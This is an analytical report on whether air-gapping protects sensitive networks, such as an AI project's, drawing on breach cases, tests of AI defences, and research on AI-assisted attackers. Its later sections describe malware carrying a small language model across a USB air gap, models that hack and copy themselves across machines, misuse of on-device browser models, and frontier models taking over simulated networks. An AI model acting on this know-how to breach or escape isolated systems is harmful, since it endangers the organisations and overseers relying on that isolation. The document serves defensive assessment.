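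In late November Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the U.S. Air Force's main cloud platform. Its programs include one that combines air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. Staff discovered the breach during upgrade work. According to Global News' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, one source told Reuters that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators run the whole platform. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

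The Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) gives a milder account, from a person familiar with the incident. This source dated the breach to early 2026, called it a minor nuisance and said it had not affected classified or mission-critical systems. The Air Force would not comment. "Minor nuisance" is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that investigators had called in Cyber Command and that the Air Force had stopped moving programs to the platform. However, Reuters' sources described what the hackers could have done from the control plane, not what they did.

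The Air Force also blocked updates to programs already on Cloud One, so staff could not install fixes just as companies were disclosing a batch of serious flaws. The connected platform temporarily lost quick updates, one of its main advantages over an isolated one. Its managers had also been as confident as any owner of an air-gapped network, and in 2023 they claimed a "100% success rate" against intruders.

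The same autumn, hackers got into a system that searches public and commercial data for intelligence. The breach exposed some unclassified information from the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. Volz, Pager and Barnes report in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that other agencies' information was probably exposed too.

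| Breach | Victims | Duration | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nine US agencies, about 100 companies | About nine months | No published total; email from several agencies |
| Microsoft cloud, 2023 | 22 organisations, more than 500 people | At least six weeks | About 60,000 State Department emails, plus others |
| Defense Manpower Data Center, 2025–26 | About 3 million people | About nine months | Opened personnel files; copying not disclosed |
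| Cloud One, 2026 | US Air Force | Possibly most of 2026 | Unknown |
| CIA and intelligence director's office, 2026 | At least two agencies | Unknown | Unknown |

The public does not know whether the intruders copied anything in the last three cases, though officials may know more than they have said. But an internet connection evidently doesn't guarantee a quick or full account of a breach. The nine months at the Defense Manpower Data Center are longer than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases.

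### When only the connected side fell

The most useful cases for comparison are those in which one organisation ran both an isolated and a connected network and the same attackers broke into the connected one. This removes some of the differences between owners and between attackers.

Kudankulam, in southern India, is the country's largest nuclear power plant. In October 2019 a sample of spying software called Dtrack appeared online, containing login details that seemed to come from the plant's network. Kaspersky had linked Dtrack to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The plant first said that an attack on its control systems was impossible because they were isolated. A day later its owner, the state-run Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed that malware had infected a computer on the internet-connected administrative network. The company said that this network was separate from the critical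 internal one, and that specialists from the Department of Atomic Energy had investigated and found the plant systems unaffected.

Pukhraj Singh, a former analyst at an Indian intelligence agency, had warned the government in early September. He said the intruders had reached a domain controller, a server that manages logins across a network. If so, they had access to much more than one computer, though they could have controlled the whole administrative network without reaching the reactors.

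Everyone who has said the isolated network at Kudankulam was unaffected has an interest in that being true. The Department of Atomic Energy oversees the company, and no outside investigator has published a report. The plant's first denial, issued before anyone there had publicly acknowledged an infection, relied on how the network was designed. The official account is still plausible, because Dtrack was built to collect information and needed a way to send it out.

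US officials gave similar assurances after SolarWinds. The Energy Department said the malware had reached only its business networks and not the national security work of its nuclear weapons agency. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said his department had seen no break-in to its classified systems. Both statements came within about ten days of the discovery, when the investigation had barely begun. A South Korean lawmaker's early assurance about the military intranet in 2016 proved wrong, but nobody has contradicted the American officials in the years since.

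The assurances about the 2026 spy agency breach are newer and have less evidence behind them. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, the intelligence director's office said there had been no disruption to classified systems, but that does not rule out a quiet theft. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, reports that an anonymous source went further, telling CyberScoop that the breach did not involve classified networks and that "no other systems are currently at risk".

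### What attackers pay

Storm-0558 worked from abroad, chose which mailboxes to read and returned when it wanted more. It took 60,000 State Department emails over six weeks, or about 1,400 a day. Attackers who rely on a clerk's USB drive to reach an air-gapped network could not explore this way. If the drive crossed the gap once a day, in or out, and each command depended on the result of the one before, they could run only about 20 commands in six weeks.

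A USB drive can carry a large volume of data, unlike covert channels, which are limited to small volumes. At 100 kilobytes each, 60,000 emails take up 6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick and takes about ten minutes to copy at 10 megabytes a second. But the attackers have to fit their files into whatever space the clerk has left free and finish copying before she unplugs the drive, without her noticing.

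| | Connected network | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | One key or infected update can open many victims | A drive, supplier or insider must reach this particular site |
| One command and its result | Seconds | Two days, with one crossing a day |
| Amount stolen | Limited mainly by what defenders notice | Limited by the carrier's drive, or a covert channel's speed |
| Correcting a mistake | Same day | Days to months; Stuxnet's second wave came eight months after its first |
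| Dependence on others | Little once inside | A person who keeps carrying the drive |

An attack on connected networks can still take a lot of work. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the US Senate in 2021 that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds operation. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core programmers. Neither number is reliable, and Microsoft, itself a victim, had reason to make the attackers look formidable. But the Russians could spread their work over 18,000 potential victims, while GoldenJackal wrote the destination for stolen files into a tool meant for a single embassy.

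An air gap therefore makes an individual target harder to hack more than it makes hacking harder in general. An intelligence service that wants any useful government secrets can usually get them more easily from connected networks. One that wants the contents of a particular isolated computer has no easier alternative, and the extra effort may not deter it. If the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, they were willing to spend years on one plant.

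### Harm that comes through the connection

Connected networks depend on the companies that supply their software, and a supplier can do harm without any intruder getting in first.

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian government hackers had obtained NSA files from the home computer of a man who had taken classified work home, apparently after identifying the files through the Kaspersky antivirus software on his machine. The New York Times reported that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use the software to search for American secrets. Newspapers later identified the man as Nghia Pho, an NSA employee sentenced to five and a half years for keeping classified material at home.

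Kaspersky replied with the results of an internal investigation. It said its software had found malware from a group widely linked to the NSA on a home computer in 2014 and, as designed, had sent back an archive of suspicious files for analysis. An analyst saw source code and documents with classification markings and told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company said it had not shared the files with anyone or searched for secrets. It also said the user had switched off the antivirus software to run a Microsoft Office piracy tool that contained a backdoor, so other people could have got into his computer.

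Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, and the American and Israeli accounts come from unnamed sources. No public evidence shows whether Russian intelligence got the files through Kaspersky. But the company itself acknowledges that its ordinary antivirus software copied secret files from a customer's computer and sent them to the company. Even an honest supplier's product would copy any file that looked like new malware, and a government can put pressure on a supplier. The US had already ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in September 2017, and it banned their sale in 2024.

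The case shows the risk of sending telemetry from a classified network to an outside company. It doesn't show that isolation would have protected the files, because Pho had already taken them home.

The American security company CrowdStrike caused a different kind of harm on 19 July 2024, when it sent its customers a faulty update. The update made the company's software try to read memory it should not have touched, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some American emergency call centres lost service, and the Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day. Technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

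An isolated network would have missed this update, because its administrator would not have carried it in within 78 minutes. The fault would have been widely known by the time she fetched the next batch. The same delay is harmful when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Such fixes are far more common than updates that break millions of machines.

Isolated networks can also fail without being attacked, and isolation does not protect them from their owners' mistakes. Volz and colleagues report that the NSA's internal classified network went down for days in November 2026, and that officials said an attack was not the cause.

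### How far the comparison supports isolation

Comparing the number of known breaches in connected and isolated networks would be misleading. Governments run far more connected computers, and breaches of connected networks are more likely to come to light because an outside company such as FireEye can discover them by chance.

The value of the data also distorts the comparison. Isolated networks hold what foreign governments most want, so they probably attract better attackers, which makes isolation look less effective than it is. The difference in value is smaller than it sounds, because connected networks hold valuable secrets too. According to a notice from the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, the US government's personnel office found in 2015 that hackers had stolen data on 21.5 million people connected with background checks. A foreign intelligence service could use such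 files to find potential recruits with access to isolated networks.

Differences in staff and scrutiny, by contrast, make isolation look more protective than it is. Isolated networks usually have fewer users, who have passed security checks, and the NSA hunts for intruders on some of them. These precautions would also protect a connected network, so they account for part of the isolated networks' better record. Nobody has measured how large any of these effects is.

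Attacks on organisations that had both kinds of network are better evidence. Agent.btz infected both connected and classified computers, but it could easily contact its operators only from the connected ones. Russian spies got into the Energy Department's business networks and, as far as anyone has said, no further. At Kudankulam the intruders appear to have stopped at the administrative network. These cases are consistent with how the attacks worked, and together they give fairly good support to the modest claim that an air gap stops most remote intrusions into an organisation's ordinary computers from reaching its most sensitive ones. South Korea's intranet shows that this protection fails as soon as someone joins the two networks.

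The comparison is much weaker evidence that isolation would stop a state determined to enter one particular site. None of the breaches of connected networks tested this, because the attackers found plenty to steal without trying to enter an isolated one.

Isolation also cannot help with work that needs the internet. After the CIA breach, Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security company Huntress, pointed out that systems for collecting open-source intelligence are hard to secure because they have to connect to the public internet, according to IBTimes UK. An agency can keep its analysts' reports on an isolated network, but it has to collect the source material on a connected computer, and somebody then has to carry the results across.

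## What would AI defences have caught, in the cloud or on site?

A national AI project that isolates its network gives up cloud-connected AI defence, so its planners need to know how much that defence would have helped. The documented intrusions offer a rough way to judge. In each case, three sets of safeguards might have stopped or exposed the intruders: cloud-connected AI defence, on-site AI defence, and plain controls that need no AI. Plain controls include switching off autorun, removing USB ports, scanning drives, checking program files for changes, and requiring two people for risky steps such as bulk copying.

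In the comparison below, the defenders have security software from late 2026 but no prior knowledge of the particular malware. Nobody has run such an experiment, so most of the answers are judgements based on tests of AI defences, which do some tasks well and others very badly.

### What the cloud sees and what it misses

A cloud service has the advantage of watching many customers at once. Suppose a new piece of malware behaves oddly enough to raise an alarm on 2% of the networks it enters. A single site relying on its own software would catch it one time in 50. If the attackers use the same malware against 200 customers of one cloud service, the chance of at least one alarm is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and the service can then warn the other customers.

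This calculation assumes that customers notice attacks independently of one another, which can be badly wrong. About 18,000 SolarWinds customers received the same backdoor in 2020, and nobody found it for about nine months. It arrived inside an update that every customer had good reason to trust, so different security products missed it for the same reason.

The cloud has no advantage of this kind when there is only one victim. For example, ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems* (2024) describes GoldenJackal's embassy tools from 2019 as custom-made. ESET's software recorded them at the time, but *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), also from ESET, explains that the company recognised the attack only after 2022, when the evidence had been in the cloud for about three years.

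A cloud service can also flag a program for closer inspection because it exists on only one network in the world. This works well at an embassy, where staff mostly use standard office software, but it would work poorly at an AI laboratory, where researchers write and run new programs all day.

### How much detection drops without a connection

AV-Comparatives, an independent Austrian laboratory, measures how much security products depend on the cloud. Its *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) used 20 Windows products to scan 10,000 recent malicious files, once with an internet connection and once without.

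| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |
| Median of all 20 | 96.3% | 97.8% |

Five of the 20 products detected as many of the files offline as online, but 11 detected at least 2.4 percentage points fewer. Microsoft's product missed 10.8% of the files offline, nearly six times the 1.9% it missed online. An isolated site can therefore avoid most of this loss by choosing a product that stores what it needs for detection on the computer.

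The test overstates the protection at isolated sites in one respect, because every product had its latest updates, while an isolated site's would be only as recent as the last disc brought in. The laboratory also chose files that were common in the field, so the results are little guide to detecting a toolkit built for one victim, which a list of known malware would miss with or without a connection. However, these scans only measured whether a product recognised a file before it ran. When the laboratory ran the files that the scans had missed, with the cloud available, every product ended up blocking at least 99%. It did not repeat this step offline, so the test does not show how many an isolated computer would have blocked.

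AV-Comparatives ran a separate test on fully offline Windows 10 computers, with no cloud connection. In its *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026), two products met every requirement for protecting industrial systems against attacks that run untrusted code. Vendors apply to take part, so the result shows that local software can meet them but not how often it does.

The closest test to a targeted attack was AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025*. Testers manually ran 15 attacks against six business products with cloud access. Three products blocked all 15, two blocked 13 and one blocked nine. Three of the attacks arrived on removable media, and 15 of those 18 attempts across the six products were stopped.

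This is encouraging but probably overstates how well the same products would work against a spy's USB drive. The vendors had volunteered and chosen their own settings, and the testers used well-known attack tools. The laboratory also counted an attack as successful only if it opened a live command channel, which a USB toolkit doesn't need on the isolated computer.

### What AI analysts can do

Security software raises far more alerts than people can investigate, and most of them are harmless, so companies have begun to use large language models to decide which alerts to dismiss and which to pass to a person. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. Each AI agent started with one alert and could search the network's activity records before deciding whether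 to dismiss it. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts. The best design dismissed 40.4% of these, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

The agents often took a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. In such cases, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This error would be dangerous against an intruder who deletes traces, as Velvet Ant did in Operation Highland by switching off its own logging. Having agents review their own decisions made them less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones into errors.

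Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence before dismissing an alert. The system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. A small model that anyone can download, with nine billion weights, did almost as well in this system, scoring 0.952 against 0.958, out of a maximum of 1, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

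The improvement is real, but the test was easy in one way. Two detection rules, both for web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that flagged every alert from those two rules as an attack would have missed only five attack alerts (2.2%) and done better than the new system. Nobody could have relied on that script beforehand, because web errors are usually harmless. But the attack alerts came mostly from noisy scanning of a web server, which is very different from what GoldenJackal did.

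The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents and 73.4% of 319 false alarms. Experienced analysts working under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real incidents and 70–80% of false alarms, although these are general estimates, not results on the same cases. If a site got 1,000 alerts a day and five were real, an agent with these detection rates would pass on about five real alerts and 265 false ones, and somebody would still have to check all 270.

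Agents investigate well when someone has already asked the right questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models a company's security records and 31 questions from a public competition about two attacks on it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won 93.9% of the points. However, the competition dates from 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the records, presumably because the answers were in their training data. For 23 of the questions, the models also received background from earlier answers.

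AI models do far worse when nobody tells them what to look for. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five leading models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and told them to find the malicious events. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of these events on average. A later round tested 11 models and none passed, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, which identifies Simbian as the test's developer. Simbian sells AI security software, so it has some interest in showing that general-purpose models can't do this alone.

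The 3.8% figure may also understate how well the models would do in practice. A defender who finds one malicious event can follow it to the others, so an agent may expose an intrusion even if it misses most of the events. But a human would have to check each flag, and the later round's limit of 50 searches per hunt leaves little room to find a well-hidden intruder. The tests don't show how often a model would find at least one real trace of someone like Velvet Ant.

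Microsoft has tested AI on malware that nobody had yet identified. In *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), an AI agent took apart nearly 4,000 files that the company's automated systems could not classify and that were newer than the models' training data. When it called a file malicious, it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 26% of the malicious files. Although these are Microsoft's own figures and the files were difficult by design, the test is probably the best published guide to how AI would do with a toolkit used once. If so, an AI check of every program entering an isolated site would be worth having, but it would miss most such toolkits.

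Other results concern the connected side, where many operations begin with an email. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own product for sorting suspicious emails that staff had reported. Analysts who used it identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They also did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious.

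The boldest claim for AI defences comes from Dream, an Israeli security company. In February 2026 its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said one of its AI agents had been the first to flag a live espionage campaign by the China-linked group Mustang Panda. He called this the first documented case of an AI system independently finding such a campaign (Weatherholtz, 2026). Dream is the only source for the claim that the AI found it unaided. The victims had opened fake US policy documents attached to emails, so they were on connected computers. Even if the claim is true, it shows AI working where telemetry is plentiful.

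### Running large models inside isolated networks

An isolated site can run AI models on its own computers, as Los Alamos and the US military already do with general-purpose ones. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. Google sells a version of its cloud that never connects to the internet and can run its Gemini models, and NATO's communications agency and Britain's Ministry of Defence have signed contracts for it. These announcements are mostly about analysis, research and office work. They show that large models can run behind an air gap, but not that anyone uses them there to catch intruders.

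Isolated copies fall behind the cloud versions because they arrive late and then stay the same until someone installs a new model. GPT-4 had been public for 14 months when Microsoft announced its isolated copy. The delay for o3 at Los Alamos was at most four months, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month that the laboratory reported o3 was in use, so it was already a generation behind. If a site installs models that are four months old and replaces them every six months, its model is always between four and ten months old.

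The test by Kassianik and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this lowers performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% at its standard setting, and the three versions of its successor, GPT-5.6, scored between 83.7% and 92.1%. Two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 73.0% and 77.8%. Doubling the smaller one's budget raised its score by less than one point. The models in the test could look up internet addresses and suspicious files in outside databases, which an isolated agent cannot do unless somebody brings in copies of those databases.

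Being a generation behind therefore appears to matter for difficult investigations but much less for sorting alerts, where a nine-billion-weight model did well once it was part of a good system. Such a model is easy to bring into an isolated network because, at one byte per weight, it takes up 9 gigabytes and fits on two or three ordinary DVDs.

An AI project has advantages that an embassy lacks. It has its own computing power, engineers who can adapt a model to its network, and perhaps a better model than any security company sells. Running the model would cost very little compared with a training run, since Kassianik and colleagues' best model cost less than a dollar per question. But the project cannot produce other organisations' records of being attacked, so even an excellent analyst there might never have seen malware that turned up at a foreign ministry the day before.

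### Plain controls

Ordinary settings can block the malicious shortcuts and autorun files that most of the known toolkits used. ESET recommends four measures:

- keeping email off the connected computers, or opening it only in a separate virtual environment
- disabling USB ports wherever staff don't need them, and cleaning every drive before it goes into an isolated computer
- blocking programs on removable drives from running
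- regularly examining the isolated computers for malware

ESET also says that security software can block several kinds of exploit if its owner keeps it up to date.

To check program files for changes, an administrator uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of each program when she installs it, and keeps the list on a disc in a safe. If anyone later changes even one character of a program, its fingerprint will no longer match the one on the list. Unlike antivirus software, this check compares files with known good ones instead of known bad ones, so it can reveal a tool that nobody has seen before. It also needs no internet connection.

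This check would have suited Operation Highland. Mitchell reports that ordinary detection struggled there because the attackers had altered trusted login programs instead of adding obviously malicious ones, and that Sygnia recommended closer monitoring of those programs. But the check has to run from a clean disc, because an intruder who controls the computer can make it report the old fingerprints. Someone must also update the list of fingerprints whenever the software changes, which is manageable for login programs but impractical for code that AI researchers rewrite every day. An AI project could therefore check its operating systems this way but would need another method for its research code.

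### The cases replayed

In the table, "documented" means there is a record of the safeguard, or a human doing the same job, detecting the intrusion. "Judgement" means the entry is inferred from how the attack worked. Cloud defences can monitor only the connected side of an isolated network, so their entries mostly cover the earliest steps of an attack.

| Case | Cloud-connected AI defence | On-site AI defence | Plain controls |
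|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz, 2008 | Judgement: when the worm ran on the first laptop, because it resembled known malware | Documented: its beacons exposed it inside the network, to a human analyst | Judgement: autorun off, before it ran on any classified computer |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Judgement: at the outside organisations, once it had spread | Judgement: when it altered the controllers, if the software watched them | Judgement: comparing the controllers' instructions with a trusted copy, using a clean computer |
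| South Korean intranet, 2016 | Judgement: when the antivirus server sent out malware | Judgement: when traffic crossed between the two networks | Judgement: inspecting the connections after maintenance |
| GoldenJackal at the embassy, 2019 | Documented: ESET recorded the tools in 2019 but recognised the attack only after 2022 | Judgement: when hidden programs started on the isolated computer | Judgement: blocking programs on drives, when someone opened the fake folder |
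| APT31 malware, found 2022 | Judgement: when it began recording every drive on a connected computer | Judgement: when the shortcut installed it | Judgement: blocking programs on drives |
| TetrisPhantom, found 2023 | Judgement: when the altered drive software ran on a connected computer | Judgement: when the same software ran on an isolated one | Judgement: comparing the drive's software with the maker's original |
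| Operation Highland, found by 2026 | Judgement: on the internet-facing servers, at the start | Judgement: when a web server began logging in to the protected segment | Judgement: checking login programs against clean copies |
| Manning, 2010 | Judgement: no step, as a secret network would not send its telemetry outside | Judgement: during the bulk copying | Judgement: disabling disc burners |
| Snowden, 2012–13 | Judgement: no step, for the same reason | Judgement: during the bulk copying | Judgement: a second person's approval for bulk copies |
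| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Judgement: no step, for the same reason | Judgement: when he searched for documents unrelated to his job | Documented: supervisors noticed in 2022 but did not report him |

Only three of the 30 entries are documented, and no AI system is known to have recognised the intrusion in any of them. The cloud column also overrates cloud defences in the South Korean case. The attackers got in through the company that supplied the ministry's antivirus software, so a cloud service from the same company might have been another way in.

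### Missing AI or neglected basics?

Eight of these ten cases depended mainly on neglected basic precautions. Agent.btz needed autorun, and the malware at the embassy and the industrial companies needed a computer that would run a program from a drive. South Korea's military left two networks connected, and the owner of the network in Operation Highland left open a login path that it believed did not exist. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira had more access, or less supervision, than their jobs required.

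Stuxnet and TetrisPhantom are the exceptions. Stuxnet used previously unknown software flaws and TetrisPhantom's makers tampered with an approved secure drive, so both got past precautions that a careful site would have thought sufficient. Using the plain controls in the table to stop them would have required unusual foresight. A good on-site AI defence might have helped most in these two cases, although no test has yet shown that it would detect malware this sophisticated.

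A basic control without AI could have stopped or revealed each of the ten intrusions, so none succeeded solely because AI defences were missing. This finding covers only known cases, which are less likely to include attackers who used better methods against careful sites. It is therefore good evidence that many sites were not well run, but weak evidence about the main threats to a well-run isolated site.

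People neglect basic security for practical reasons, as the Creech drone crews showed when they needed an exemption from the limits on removable drives. That is a reasonable argument for using software, which doesn't get tired or make exceptions for a colleague, but much of the monitoring needs no AI. Manning copied about 250,000 cables in two months, or roughly 4,000 a day, so an alarm set at 1,000 documents a day would have gone off almost immediately.

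Teixeira is a better example of where AI could help. He looked up hundreds of documents over more than a year, too few for a simple limit to catch, and each search would have looked innocent on its own. A model given his job description, which was to maintain computers, could have flagged his reading about the war in Ukraine. But his supervisors had already noticed this, so an alert would have helped only if it had gone to someone willing to act on it.

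## Do AI-assisted attackers reduce the value of isolation?

Much of an air gap's value against a skilled intruder comes from keeping human operators out. Malware on an isolated computer can follow only the instructions its makers built into it or send on a later drive, which is why Stuxnet had to carry a complete plan of attack. An AI model that travelled with the malware could do some of the operators' work by examining the computer it landed on and deciding what to do next. Researchers have shown parts of this in laboratories, but the models that have done best in hacking tests are far too large to travel on an employee's USB stick.

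### An operator on the drive

Such malware would contain a model and a short program. The program would give the model a goal and a description of the computer, carry out the action the model outputs, and feed back the result to get the next action. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) predicts that cyber operations will depend less on fixed scripts as such agents improve.

An AI model would mainly save the attacker time. A chain of ten commands that takes 20 days by daily USB drive might take one night if a model already inside the network ran it, and the results would leave on the drive the next day.

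A model could also help attackers make better use of the little data they can get across the air gap. GoldenJackal's tools picked documents by age or by words in their names, while a model could read the documents and keep the few that mattered. It could then summarize those on one page, which a covert channel running at 1,000 bits a second would send in about 24 seconds.

In a sabotage attack, a model inside the isolated network might recognise equipment that the attackers had not expected, which Stuxnet could not do. But it would have no copy of the plant to test its attack on, and nobody outside could correct a mistake until data next crossed the air gap.

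The published designs are more modest than this. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes malware for isolated machines that carries a small model, uses it to write new code for carrying out prewritten instructions, and tests the code before using it. Because the code differs each time, a list of known malware would be little use against it. However, the attackers still choose the tasks, so the model does more to vary the code than to decide what the malware does. Comparing a computer's programs with a list of approved ones should still reveal an unfamiliar program on its disk.

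### How much computing power it needs

A computer has to hold a model in memory to run it at a useful speed, so the model's size limits which computers can run it. The table assumes one byte per weight and a cheap USB stick that copies 10 megabytes a second.

| Weights in the model | File size | Time to copy | Computer that could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 gigabytes | 2.5 minutes | Ordinary office computer |
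| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 45 minutes | Workstation with plenty of memory |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | Data-centre servers |

The malware study used only models with fewer than 1.5 billion weights, because loading a larger one might trigger the victim's memory monitoring. The drives that Ruby Jumper's tools already infect must have at least 2 gigabytes free, so models that size would fit on them.

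Larger models can do more. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a freely downloadable model with 27 billion weights copied itself across four test machines in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. The machines were simple targets and were connected to one another. On an isolated network, each computer the model copied itself to would have to be powerful enough to run it, and few office networks have many such computers.

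An intruder might instead use a model that is already on the computer. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) reports that the small model built into Google's Chrome browser could carry out a multi-step attack on its own once malware was on the computer. Microsoft is adding similar models to its browser and to some Windows machines. An administrator can easily keep these models off an isolated network by leaving them out of the standard installation.

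Some isolated sites, such as the one at Los Alamos, run large models on purpose, and these are harder to do without. *Living off the Local Model* cites earlier work on intruders who use a victim's own AI servers. A site's large model would be far more capable than anything on a USB stick, but the site could log every request and train or instruct the model to refuse suspicious ones.

### What models have done in simulated attacks

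The best evidence on what a capable model can do inside a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

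AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the test did not show how well it could attack industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges by May.

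Both ranges were easy in important ways. Each test began with the attacker already inside the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have raised an alarm.

With help from the US security company SpecterOps, AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way through. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

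| Range | Reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

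An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time. The successful models had to take control of the Windows machines in the company's research division, starting without any login details. They tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, presumably for an unusually fast run.

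AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. The institute had also disabled one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

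### How much Zero Energy resembles an isolated site

Zero Energy differs from an ordinary business in some ways that make it more like an isolated government network. It ran entirely on local machines with no cloud services, which AISI called "unusual today", according to Help Net Security. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. A project that relied on its air gap and did not watch for intruders inside would be in much the same position as the fictional company.

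A misconfigured router at the range's boundary also let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI's account of the test, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The fault remained even though specialists had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the NCSC had helped to review its security. South Korea's military made a similar mistake with its intranet. Capable models make such errors more dangerous because an attacker can use them to try, with little effort, every way into a network that is only segmented.

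The results are much weaker evidence about a true air gap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or about 1,300 a second. A computer that managed 50 a second would need 17 days, or less if many of the tokens were text the model was rereading, which takes less computation than writing. In addition, outsiders can use the model only through OpenAI's service, so attackers would have to steal its weights before they could carry it into an isolated network.

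Attackers can already download open models and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

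That forecast concerns the best open models, which are usually far too large for an office computer. The models that matter most for an ordinary air gap must fit on a drive and run on the machines inside. Nobody has published results for these smaller models on a range as hard as Zero Energy, though they are improving too. Because its computers are less powerful, an isolated embassy is safer from this kind of attack than an isolated data centre, which could run almost any model somebody brought in.

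### Software fixes that arrive by disc

AI can also help attackers who don't run a model inside the isolated network. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that the latest models find software flaws efficiently, and that attackers will be able to use such flaws faster and on a larger scale. Attackers targeting an isolated network may therefore find more unknown flaws of the kind that let malware run from a USB drive. They may also need less time to exploit a flaw after the software's maker publishes a fix, since they can compare the old program with the new one.

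The second effect is worse for isolated sites than for connected ones because isolated sites install fixes later. Suppose a site installs fixes every 30 days and software makers publish them at random times in between. If attackers take 20 days to turn a fix into a working attack, a third of the flaws leave the site exposed, and the average exposure over all flaws is less than two days. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 97% of the flaws leave the site exposed, and the average rises to 14 days.

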